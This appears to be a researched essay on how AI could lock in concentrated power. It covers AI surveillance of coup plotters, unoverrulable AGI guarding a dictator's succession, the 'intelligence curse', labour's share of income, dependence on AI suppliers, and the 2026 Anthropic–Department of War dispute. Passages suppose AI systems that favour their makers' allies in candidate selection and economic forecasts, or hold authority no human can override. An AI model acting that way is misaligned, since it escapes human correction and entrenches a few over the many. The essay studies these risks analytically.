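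Guards are dangerous to a dictator because they are armed and close to him. AI can already search officers' messages, movements and payments for signs of a plot. If plotters ran a 5% risk of exposure each time they approached a possible recruit, they would have a 60% chance of keeping the secret through ten approaches. If AI monitoring raised that risk to 20%, their chance would fall to 11%. The head of the monitoring system would then become dangerous too, since he could hide his own plot and falsely accuse others of plotting. The dictator could protect himself by having AGI run the system, or by replacing the guards with obedient machines.

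Supporters who command no troops can also bring a ruler down by backing a rival. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) uses selectorate theory to explain when they will do so. The selectorate is everyone with a recognised say in choosing the leader, which might mean all voters in a democracy or the senior party members in a dictatorship. The winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

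Suppose a leader has $1,000 and could spend it on a public good worth $20 to everyone. If he needs ten supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If he needs 100, he can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. Leaders who need few supporters therefore tend to favour bribes over good government.

A rival could offer a leader's supporters more, but they could not be sure he would keep them on after he won. In the model, a defector's chance of keeping a place in the rival's coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. In a simplified version with no public goods, the leader has $1,000 a year and needs ten supporters, who value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. A rival offers each of them $100 in the first year, which is the most he can afford.

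| Size of selectorate | Defector's chance of keeping a place | Total the leader must pay each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $1,000 |
| 20 | 50% | $182 |
| 100 | 10% | $110 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $101 |

A dictator can pay supporters less when they are easy to replace. AI that could do an official's job would make that official easier to replace, and today's AI can already do parts of the work of clerks, censors and police. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition. But a dictator whose supporters are already easy to replace would save little by making them more so. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 saves him only $9 a year. AGI would make a bigger difference by reducing the number of people he needs.

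The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than it first appeared. Its creators had reported that coalition size predicted growth, civil liberties and public health better than democracy did. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that their statistical method in effect left democracy out of the comparison. With democracy properly included, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed direction. These results concern what governments provide, so they don't refute the argument about loyalty, but that argument is more a plausible model than an established finding.

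### Succession

With these tools, a dictator might be able to prevent revolts and coups for the rest of his life. Lock-in would also require him and a long line of successors to each hand power to someone who shared his aims, which is the weakest step in the argument.

Suppose each ruler lasts 25 years and each handover has a 90% chance of preserving the regime's values. The values then have about a 1.5% chance of surviving a thousand years. If the chance at each handover is 99%, they have a 67% chance of surviving a thousand years but only a 2% chance of surviving ten thousand.

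The communist regimes did far worse at preserving what their leaders wanted. After Stalin died, Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and made acknowledging Stalin's crimes part of the official party line. The colleagues who removed him suppressed discussion of those crimes, but they did not bring back mass killing. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years. It chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and he lost control of his reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping took power within a few years of Mao's death and in effect privatised farming. The Chinese Communist Party has entrenched itself very successfully and still rules today, but it abandoned much of what Mao wanted.

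Caplan thinks these regimes could have tried much harder to keep sceptics out of power. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners, and Mao could have had Deng killed. Future rulers might use brain scans to find hidden sceptics, or genetic engineering to breed loyal citizens. Today's AI can search a candidate's messages for signs of doubt, but an ambitious sceptic would not write his doubts down, and one such person at the top is enough to undo his predecessors' work.

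Even if screening worked perfectly, the ruler's heirs would control the system after his death and could change what it looks for. To bind them, he would need something they could not alter, such as an AGI with authority over the security forces, perhaps one that could consult a preserved copy of his mind. This could happen without a rapid intelligence explosion. But he would have to set it up while he was alive, and if his heirs could not overrule the AI, he might not be able to either. Officials who hoped to succeed him would also have strong reason to sabotage it.

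Longer life would postpone the problem of succession. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine could have kept them in their prime. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Putin could stay until 2036, when he will be 83. Putting off a handover may make it harder when it comes. China had orderly handovers in 2002 and 2012, but officials who rose after that have never taken part in one at the top.

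Keeping power can also conflict with keeping values. The Chinese Communist Party probably survived in part because it was willing to change its economic policy so much. A regime that made its values unalterable would lose that option.

### Police states that fell

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens, and a vast network of informants. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The security forces were ready for them but did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi knew that people were unhappy. The regime fell because its leaders were unwilling to order a massacre and Moscow would not rescue them, and better surveillance would not have changed either of these.

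Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria had several intelligence agencies, which spied on one another as well as on the public. It collapsed in late 2024, within two weeks of the start of a rebel offensive. Many soldiers abandoned their posts, and Russia and Iran, which had saved Assad before, did not rescue him this time. AI-controlled weapons that kept fighting might have held the cities for longer, but they would have cost money, and his government was nearly bankrupt.

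China's surveillance system failed to prevent protests in November 2022, when a deadly fire in Ürümqi set off demonstrations in many cities against Covid restrictions. Police used phone data to trace participants, but within two weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. Surveillance may work better against organisers the police already know than against crowds that form within a day, and even a well-equipped government may find it safer to make concessions.

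### Pressure from abroad

Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian states that exist alongside freer ones. If they allow contact with the outside world, their future leaders may compare it with their own country and lose faith, as Soviet party members did. If they cut themselves off, they stop learning from others and fall behind, until a foreign power can remove them at little risk. The dilemma is less severe for authoritarian states, because many of them give their citizens a reasonably good life.

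AGI might free a closed country from this dilemma by doing the research it now has to copy, and a dictatorship with enough AI workers might even outgrow the democracies. Today's AI cannot do that for a country that has cut itself off from foreign chips. Nuclear weapons already offer partial protection. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to invade. That protection would last only until someone found a defence against its missiles.

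Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last a thousand or more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. Cheap genetic screening for personality changes his estimate much less, to 3% if parents are free to choose and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. All these numbers are guesses, but Caplan's imply that the existence of other countries threatens a dictatorship more than gaps in its control at home do.

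A world with several countries would offer less protection if they were all dictatorships. In *1984* three totalitarian powers share the world, and none of their elites can see a better way of life anywhere. The surveillance trade could make such a world more likely, since it lets governments buy tools of control that they could not develop. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. But if even one of the buyers liberalised and prospered, the elites of the others would again see a better way of life.

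## Rulers and owners who no longer need other people's labour

Even a ruler who never faces an election has selfish reasons to keep his people healthy and educated, because they do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. If AI and robots could replace them in all these roles, those reasons would disappear, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that most people would then lose their power. They take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be worse governed and poorer than their resources would suggest. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

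1. States and companies look after ordinary people mainly because people make money for them or could threaten them.
2. AI that can replace human labour would make people economically useless to them. By replacing soldiers and police, it would also make people less of a threat.
3. Over the long run, states and companies follow their incentives, partly because rivals overtake those that don't.
4. Rulers and owners would therefore share less of their power and wealth.

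This could happen without a coup or AI that improves itself. Drago and Laine expect AI to advance continuously and several powers to have it, with slow progress in robotics limiting its effect on the physical world. In their account, replacing workers with AI lets those at the top do without everyone else, as a decisive lead does in the standard argument.

For the third premise, they draw on research into ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and it was this elite that ruled. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. The example shows that military technology can change who holds power, but the shift took centuries, and many other things changed in that time. The spread of the vote and the politics of oil provide better evidence.

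### Why elites gave people the vote

In the nineteenth century, the elites of several European countries gave the vote to people who could then tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites did this to avoid revolution. They support the argument with a mathematical model and the histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

A frightened elite makes a more believable promise by giving the poor the vote than by handing out money. The poor would expect the money to stop once the danger had passed, whereas the vote lets them set taxes even after that.

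Suppose poor people earn 50 a year under the elite and would have 80 in a democracy. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth but still leave them with 70 a year. They value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. If they have a chance to revolt in only one year out of ten, handouts that raise their income to 80 in those years are worth about as much as a steady 56 a year. That is less than 70, so they will revolt unless they get the vote. If they have a chance in eight years out of ten, the handouts are worth about 75 a year, and the elite can stay in power by paying them.

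So a well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but no real democracy until 1919. In Britain, years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". More riots came before the Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Income inequality then fell, with the Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same income, 1 when one person has all of it) going from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

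Historians have also suggested that elites extended the vote because they had come to believe in equality. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden acted on them, but they accept that changing values mattered more when British women won the vote, and they say the American evidence is more mixed. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argue that most of the British elite gained from reform because politicians who had to please many voters spent less on favours for a few and more on public goods such as sanitation.

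Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports only part of the intelligence curse argument. In it, the poor get the vote because they can revolt, whether or not the rich need their labour. If the model is right, people who lost their jobs to AI could keep their political influence as long as they could still revolt, but they would lose it if machines replaced the police and the army. If loyal robots cut the value of a revolution in the example from 70 to 40, the elite would not have to offer anything.

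The model is also little help in predicting whether people who already have the vote would keep it, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take it back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but think people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, but took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Exclusion is hard partly because people resist it, and AI might make that resistance easier to overcome.

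### Oil and autocracy

A government funded by oil needs few of its people to work or pay taxes, so oil states are a partial preview of what Drago and Laine fear. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared countries that were similar in income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) and democracy score five years earlier.

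A country whose fuel exports equalled 30% of its economic output scored about one point lower than a similar country with none. By his estimates, a country would have to triple its income per person to gain that point back. Other minerals had a slightly larger effect for the same value of exports.

Ross describes several ways this could happen. A government with oil money can tax lightly and buy support, so people demand less of it. It can also spend the money on soldiers and police. Oil wealth may fail to create the skilled jobs that give workers bargaining power, which is the idea closest to Drago and Laine's. The idea about taxes is more doubtful. Ross quotes one specialist who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

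In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding itself. Using data going back to the nineteenth century, they found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. In many versions of the analysis, resources seemed to help democracy.

The two sides disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Ross mostly compares countries with one another. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Portugal, but it was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so something in its history may explain the difference. Haber and Menaldo compare each country with its own past, which rules out such lasting differences as an explanation. Ross had tried this too, and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. But his data covered only 27 years, in which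 many oil states hardly changed their form of government. If oil keeps a dictatorship in place, the country's democracy score stays the same, so comparing it with its own past shows little about oil's effect unless researchers can estimate what would have happened without the oil.

They also disagree about which period matters. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, went back to Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that oil did harm democracy, but only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, which governments took when they nationalised their oil industries. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, likewise suggest that the curse may exist only at certain times or in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

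If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A government that nationalised AI would be in much the same position as the oil states after the 1970s. If private companies kept the profits, the government would have to tax those companies. It would then depend more on them, and perhaps less on its citizens, so power could pass to the companies' owners.

Dictators with similar amounts of oil have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor around 1970 and later earned about $8,000 per person a year from resources. By 2010 child mortality in Oman had fallen from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea had fallen only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's spent more on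 welfare because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine argue that such a ruler could return to repression later, and that AI would help him detect a revolt before it began.

### Norway as a hard case

Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world, which counts against the view that easy money ruins governments. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen.

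Drago and Laine answer that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. They cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, since their institutions would also be in place before AI replaced their workers.

But Norway has always depended on its people's labour. Oil provides about 30% of the government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and most of the rest depends on Norwegians who work and spend. A Norwegian government that ignored them would soon run short of money, nurses and soldiers. Norway's example therefore shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not whether they would survive once the government had no practical need of its citizens.

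### Labour's share when machines can do every job

In most rich countries, workers receive between 60% and 80% of national income as wages, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain that capital's share has stayed fairly stable because machines need people to run them. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. If doubling the number of machines cuts what each one earns by 60%, the owners' total income falls by 20%, while workers, now better equipped, earn more.

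If machines could do every job, a shortage of workers would not limit production. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. Suppose robots then become able to replace people completely, each new robot earns as much as the last, and wages stay the same.

| Times capital has doubled | Owners' income | Wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 43% |
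| 3 | 320 | 60 | 16% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 60 | 4% |
| 10 | 40,960 | 60 | 0.1% |

If capital doubled every five years, labour's share of income would drop to about 4% in 25 years, even if nobody took a pay cut. Wages could also fall, because no employer would pay a person more than a robot would cost for the same work.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share would approach zero only under extreme assumptions. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital would have to keep earning enough to attract new investment however much of it there was. Investment could stop being worthwhile if land or energy ran short, or if rapid progress made equipment obsolete. If savers want a 4% return and a $100 machine loses 7% of its value a year, the machine has to earn $11 a year to be worth buying. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate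 that AI chips lose 30% a year, which would raise the figure to $34. Investors would then stop buying sooner as machines became plentiful and each earned less. Albrecht thinks capital's share might rise to 60% or 70% and then stay there.

That would be a very different world from the one in the last row of the table. If the economy grew tenfold and labour's share halved to 30%, total wages would still be five times what they are now. Workers would also have some bargaining power, because they could withhold their labour. How much this helped would depend on which workers were still needed. A few thousand people whose jobs only humans could do might be able to stop the economy by striking, while everyone else had no such power.

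The data so far show little sign of such a shift. Most studies find that firms cannot easily replace workers with capital. Trammell and Patel do note that capital's share in American business has recently reached as much as 44%, above its historical range of 20–40%, but a change of this size could have many causes.

### How inheritance could settle who is rich

Today, people born without wealth can become rich by working, inventing something or founding a company. If AI did all of this better than people, only those who already owned capital could become rich. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of an earlier version of Laine's argument, everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so the ranking of fortunes would never change.

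Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen. Rich people tend to save more, and they can buy into private companies that small investors cannot. Suppose one family has ten times as much as another. If the richer family's fortune grows by 12% a year and the other's by 10%, it will have about 25 times as much after 50 years and 60 times after a century. In the United States, the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. Many poorer families have most of their wealth in a house, which would do little to help them profit from automation.

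Family fortunes have often ended when an heir wasted the money. Trusts already limit what heirs can spend, and AI trustees might enforce those limits more strictly. But war, revolution and state collapse have also wiped out fortunes, so the distribution of wealth would last only if the political order did. Showing that the political order would last requires a separate argument, such as the one Finnveden and colleagues make about institutions run by AGI. Without a lasting political order, inheritance could entrench a class of owners for generations but would not lock in their position.

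### Elections that decide very little

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how this might look from the outside. Americans still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, relying on AI systems that favour politicians friendly to the technology companies running those systems. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising bigger handouts, and voters are satisfied because they are getting richer. A few owners decide foreign policy, where investment goes and what information people see.

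In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger between two of them. Economic models made with the help of one company's AI predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States and cause an economic collapse, and the proposal goes no further. The story begins with an intelligence explosion, but a government could also gradually come to depend on a few taxpayers.

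Qureshi pointed out to Hadshar that big companies already influence elections. Hadshar replied that she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving now. Her main worry is that people would lose their ability to work, the one valuable thing that nobody can now take from them. She expects a large intelligence explosion to greatly widen the gap between the few and the many, but thinks unequal access to AI would be a serious problem even without one.

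Voters in her scenario could still elect someone who promised to tax the owners. The owners stay in charge only if they control who can run, or if voters don't understand what is happening or don't mind. The owners would also have to cooperate with one another, which is difficult because companies that compete for government contracts often want different laws, and a politician could play them off against each other. The scenario is therefore most plausible where a few companies dominate both AI and the news, and where voters are used to living on state payments.

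### Using power before it goes

Voters still have both jobs and votes, so they could act before they lose their jobs. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard, but they would not need this incentive once machines did the work. People also tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

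Owners could respond to higher taxes by moving their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so he puts all his profits into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, he will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about eight years. If it earns 100%, as it might in a fully automated economy, this will take less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think only a global progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Countries can put pressure on tax havens, as the United States did in 2010 when it used the threat of a 30% levy to make Switzerland give up banking secrecy. But a haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

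Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt the people it was supposed to help, because less investment means lower wages while production still needs workers. A heavy tax on capital therefore hurts workers most while they still have the power to demand it. By the time it would hurt them least, they may have lost that power.

Governments could instead give everyone a stake early on, for example through a national fund that bought shares in AI companies while they were still affordable. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing the gains. Spreading ownership rather than income would also give people votes in the companies that used the machines. But shares only have value if courts and police enforce their owners' rights. If machines did that enforcement and a small group controlled them, the group could cancel everyone else's shares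 as easily as it could cancel their benefits.

Drago and Laine want developers to keep people useful by building AI that makes workers better at their jobs instead of replacing them. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to rely on this approach permanently. They argue that if wages kept rising, building machines to replace people would become more and more profitable, and eventually someone would do it. They suggest that people might keep some power because they could still do harm, for example with engineered viruses. The ability to do harm would be a dangerous basis for democracy. A virus would also threaten other citizens more than it threatened a government run by machines, and that government might respond by watching everyone more closely.

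People might not need power to live well, because supporting them would cost so little. Paying every American $100,000 a year would take about $34 trillion, which is more than the American economy produces now but would be about 1% of output if the economy grew a hundredfold. Even fairly selfish owners might pay that to live among contented people, and rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to be cruel.

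Drago and Laine doubt that anyone should rely on this, since neither greed nor competition between states has disappeared as the world has grown richer. A government in an arms race might decide it needed the 1% for weapons, and people with no leverage could not stop it. Drago and Laine also expect governments to be less generous to foreigners than to their own citizens. Hadshar points out that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, though they could easily afford to prevent it. Poor countries that caught up with rich ones mostly did so by putting their cheap labour to better use, which would no longer work. Natural resources would not make up for this, because they earn only about 5% of the world's income. People in countries that owned little AI would have to depend on the generosity of governments they could not vote for.

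## Dependence on AI systems that cannot be switched off or replaced

A government that replaces its officials with AI comes to depend on the AI, and perhaps on the company that supplies it, instead of on the officials. Dependence here means that an institution keeps the legal right to stop or replace an AI system but cannot bear the consequences of doing so.

Suppose a benefits agency has 2,000 caseworkers who each decide 50 claims a month. It hands the work to an AI system and keeps only 200 caseworkers. The minister can still legally order the system switched off at any time, but the remaining staff could then decide only 10,000 of the 100,000 claims that arrive each month. If the agency hired 100 competent people a month, it would need a year and a half to get back to full strength, and by then 855,000 people would be waiting. The minister would therefore give the order only in an emergency.

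Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can delegate decisions to AI without being disempowered, as long as they can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement. People could lose these abilities without an intelligence explosion. Slow progress might even make the problem worse, because staff would have more time to leave and skills more time to fade.

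### Four sources of dependence

Switching costs are the costs of moving to another system that would do the job equally well, including transferring records, rewriting connected software, testing the new system and retraining staff. These costs tie an institution to one supplier. Competition, lost skills and links between systems can tie it to AI in general.

People who rely on AI may lose skill within months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did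 without AI.

The AI may not have caused the whole drop. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies in the second period, which suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

Some skills last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when instruments had failed. Doctors and pilots who learned their jobs before automation can at least practise these skills again, but their successors may never have learned them.

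When systems depend on one another, stopping one can stop many others. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines around the world cancelled thousands of flights. If the tax office, the courts and the hospitals came to rely on the benefits agency's AI to check identities, the minister could no longer switch it off without disrupting them too.

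Competition can also make it too damaging to stop using AI. A bank that went back to human loan officers would take days to make decisions that other banks made in seconds. An army that gave up AI during a war could lose battles. Whole societies can face similar pressure.

### Why buyers get stuck with one technology

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how buyers become tied to a technology. They also call this lock-in, but it usually lasts only decades.

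W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models buyers who choose in turn between two technologies. Their preferences differ, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns.

Suppose government offices are choosing between AI systems A and B. Each office values its preferred system at 10 and the other at 7. Every office that already uses a system makes that system worth 2 more to the next office, because more trained staff and compatible tools are available.

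| Office | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | A |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B |
| 3 | B | 9 | 12 | B |
| 4 | B | 9 | 14 | B |
| 5 | A | 12 | 13 | B |
| 6 | A | 12 | 15 | B |

Once B is two offices ahead, even offices that prefer A choose B, and B's lead keeps growing. If each new office is equally likely to prefer either system, there is a 97% chance that one system will get two offices ahead by the time the tenth office has chosen. Which system does so depends on the order in which the offices happen to choose. Without increasing returns, each system would end up with about half the offices.

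The winner may also be the worse technology. Paul David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that this had happened with the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments which suggested that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

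In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the Navy experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. A more careful government test in 1956 found no benefit from retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a standard is much worse than the alternative, somebody can make money by helping people switch. In the example above, the maker of A could win the fifth office with a discount worth slightly more than 1. The sixth office would then value A at 14 and B at 13, and would choose A without a discount.

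Their objection doesn't undermine Arthur's mathematics, but it suggests that buyers are much more likely to get stuck with a slightly inferior system than with a terrible one. The objection applies quite well to AI today. Language models take instructions in ordinary language, so replacing one is often easier than replacing a database, and AI can help rewrite the connected software. Suppliers also overtake one another often. Switching would become harder if a system built up years of records and ways of working that its successor could not use.

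Even very successful standards rarely last. VHS tapes beat Betamax in the 1980s, but DVDs had replaced them by the mid-2000s. The QWERTY keyboard layout has survived for about 150 years, but its disadvantages for typists are small. If a standard has a 2% chance of being displaced each year, it has an even chance of lasting 34 years and about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand.

Dependence on an AI system would last much longer only if the system or its owner had power over what replaced it. For example, an administration might let its AI choose its successors, write the rules for buying software and decide which AI research to permit. Lasting dependence would also require a way to keep values from drifting, such as one of those Finnveden and colleagues propose, and protection from foreign powers that had made other choices.

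### How a supplier could turn dependence into control

The simplest way for a supplier to exploit a customer's dependence is to charge more. Suppose a supplier and its rival both charge $10 million a year for equally good systems, and switching would cost the customer $30 million. Over five years, that is $6 million a year, so a customer that plans five years ahead will stay until the supplier's price exceeds $16 million a year. Overcharging makes the supplier richer but does not by itself give it influence over what the customer does.

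A supplier can gain power over customers who depend on it by threatening to withdraw its service. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink and had no good substitute, so a private citizen's decision limited what it could do in a war. But a supplier that makes such threats gives its customers a strong reason to prepare to leave.

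A supplier can use its terms of use to forbid particular actions while continuing to serve the customer. This is more precise than withdrawing service and easier to defend in public, since the supplier can say that the customer agreed to the terms.

If a whole administration relied on a model, the values trained into it could matter more than any contract. Suppose the model decides a million applications a year and wrongly rejects one in a hundred because of a slant from its training. That is 10,000 people a year, yet an official who checked a few dozen cases might not notice. Unlike a secret loyalty, the slant could arise without anyone planning it. Replacing the model would remove that slant but might introduce a different one.

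Stead and Hobbs expect that whoever controls the AI infrastructure governments depend on could dictate terms to them and resist regulation. A powerful state can push back by threatening its suppliers with laws, prosecutions and lost contracts. A small country that runs its administration on a foreign company's AI has few such threats to make, and the company's own government might order it to cut the country off.

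### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US Department of War began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. By early 2026 it was using them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Claude was also part of Maven, a data platform that Palantir runs for the military.

On 9 January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told senior officials that the Department of War must have AI models without usage rules that might limit lawful military applications, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the department was pressing four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes".

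Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible. The government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life.

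On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stressed that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it. The worry is reasonable, because if soldiers come to rely on a tool, a company could in effect make military policy by changing what the tool will do. But a law that permits mass surveillance may be a poor guide to what a government should do with AI, and in this case it was the supplier that refused to allow such use.

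Amodei said the department had threatened to remove Claude, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to force the safeguards' removal under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. Anthropic refused to remove the safeguards. On 27 February President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company and allowed six months for a handover. The formal supply-chain risk designation that followed applied only to work for the department.

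The department could not stop using Claude at once. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) described reports that it was still using Claude in operations against Iran. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other models. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that about 90% of the work on classified systems, including all of Maven, had moved by 10 September.

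The Pentagon had planned to finish replacing Claude by the end of August but missed the date because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). It had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The replacement took about seven months. Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), though Palantir had a commercial interest in saying so.

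The government had most of the leverage. Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, but it accepted that the Department of War could choose other suppliers, offered to keep Claude available until those suppliers were ready, and never threatened to cut the military off. The government could cancel a contract worth up to $200 million and frighten away other customers. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the dispute also won the company admirers, and the D.C. Circuit cited evidence that it might have gained financially from refusing.

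The judges' April order noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, including its built-in safeguards. A customer that can't inspect such updates has to trust the company that writes them. The judges asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked after delivery.

The courts have since disagreed about how far the government may go. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the department could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic through a wider blacklist (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and Morse thinks the court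 probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Former officials who support the company warn that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). If they are right, other suppliers will be slower to refuse the government.

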